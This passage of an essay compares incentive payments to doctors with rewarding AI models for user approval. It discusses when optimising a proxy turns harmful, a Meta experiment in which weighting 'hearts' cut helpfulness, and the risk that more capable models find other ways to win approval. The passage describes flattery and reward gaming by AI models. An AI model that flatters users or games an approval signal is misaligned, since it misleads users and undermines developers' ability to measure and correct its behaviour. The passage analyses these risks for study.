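A researcher who studied only payments up to 0.5 would see quality rise in both cases. At a payment of 5, however, one doctor has stopped practising careful medicine, while the other has doubled her effort. Medicare's tiny payments for pain scores were closer to those at the top of the table than to those at the bottom. One would expect payments that small to appear harmless, as these did, whether or not a strong reward for approval is dangerous.

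The human cases don't justify predicting disaster from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the known ways proxies fail don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes the target worse.

Powerful optimisers can also fail in ways that are easy to catch. When the mathematician George Dantzig used his optimisation method to plan his diet, the computer's plan included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he took vinegar off the list of foods. Mistakes are harder to catch if the people checking a system are the ones whose approval it was trained to get.

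Developers can at least test several strengths of reward, which hospitals have rarely done. In Meta's experiment, tripling the weight on hearts quadrupled the loss in the helpfulness score. This is a reason to keep the weight low in that model, but a more capable model might find other ways to earn hearts. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* presents a positive view of current models but serious worry about future ones. It treats bad behaviour that developers can easily detect and train away as the easy version of the problem. Flattery fits that description only if developers measure something besides approval.
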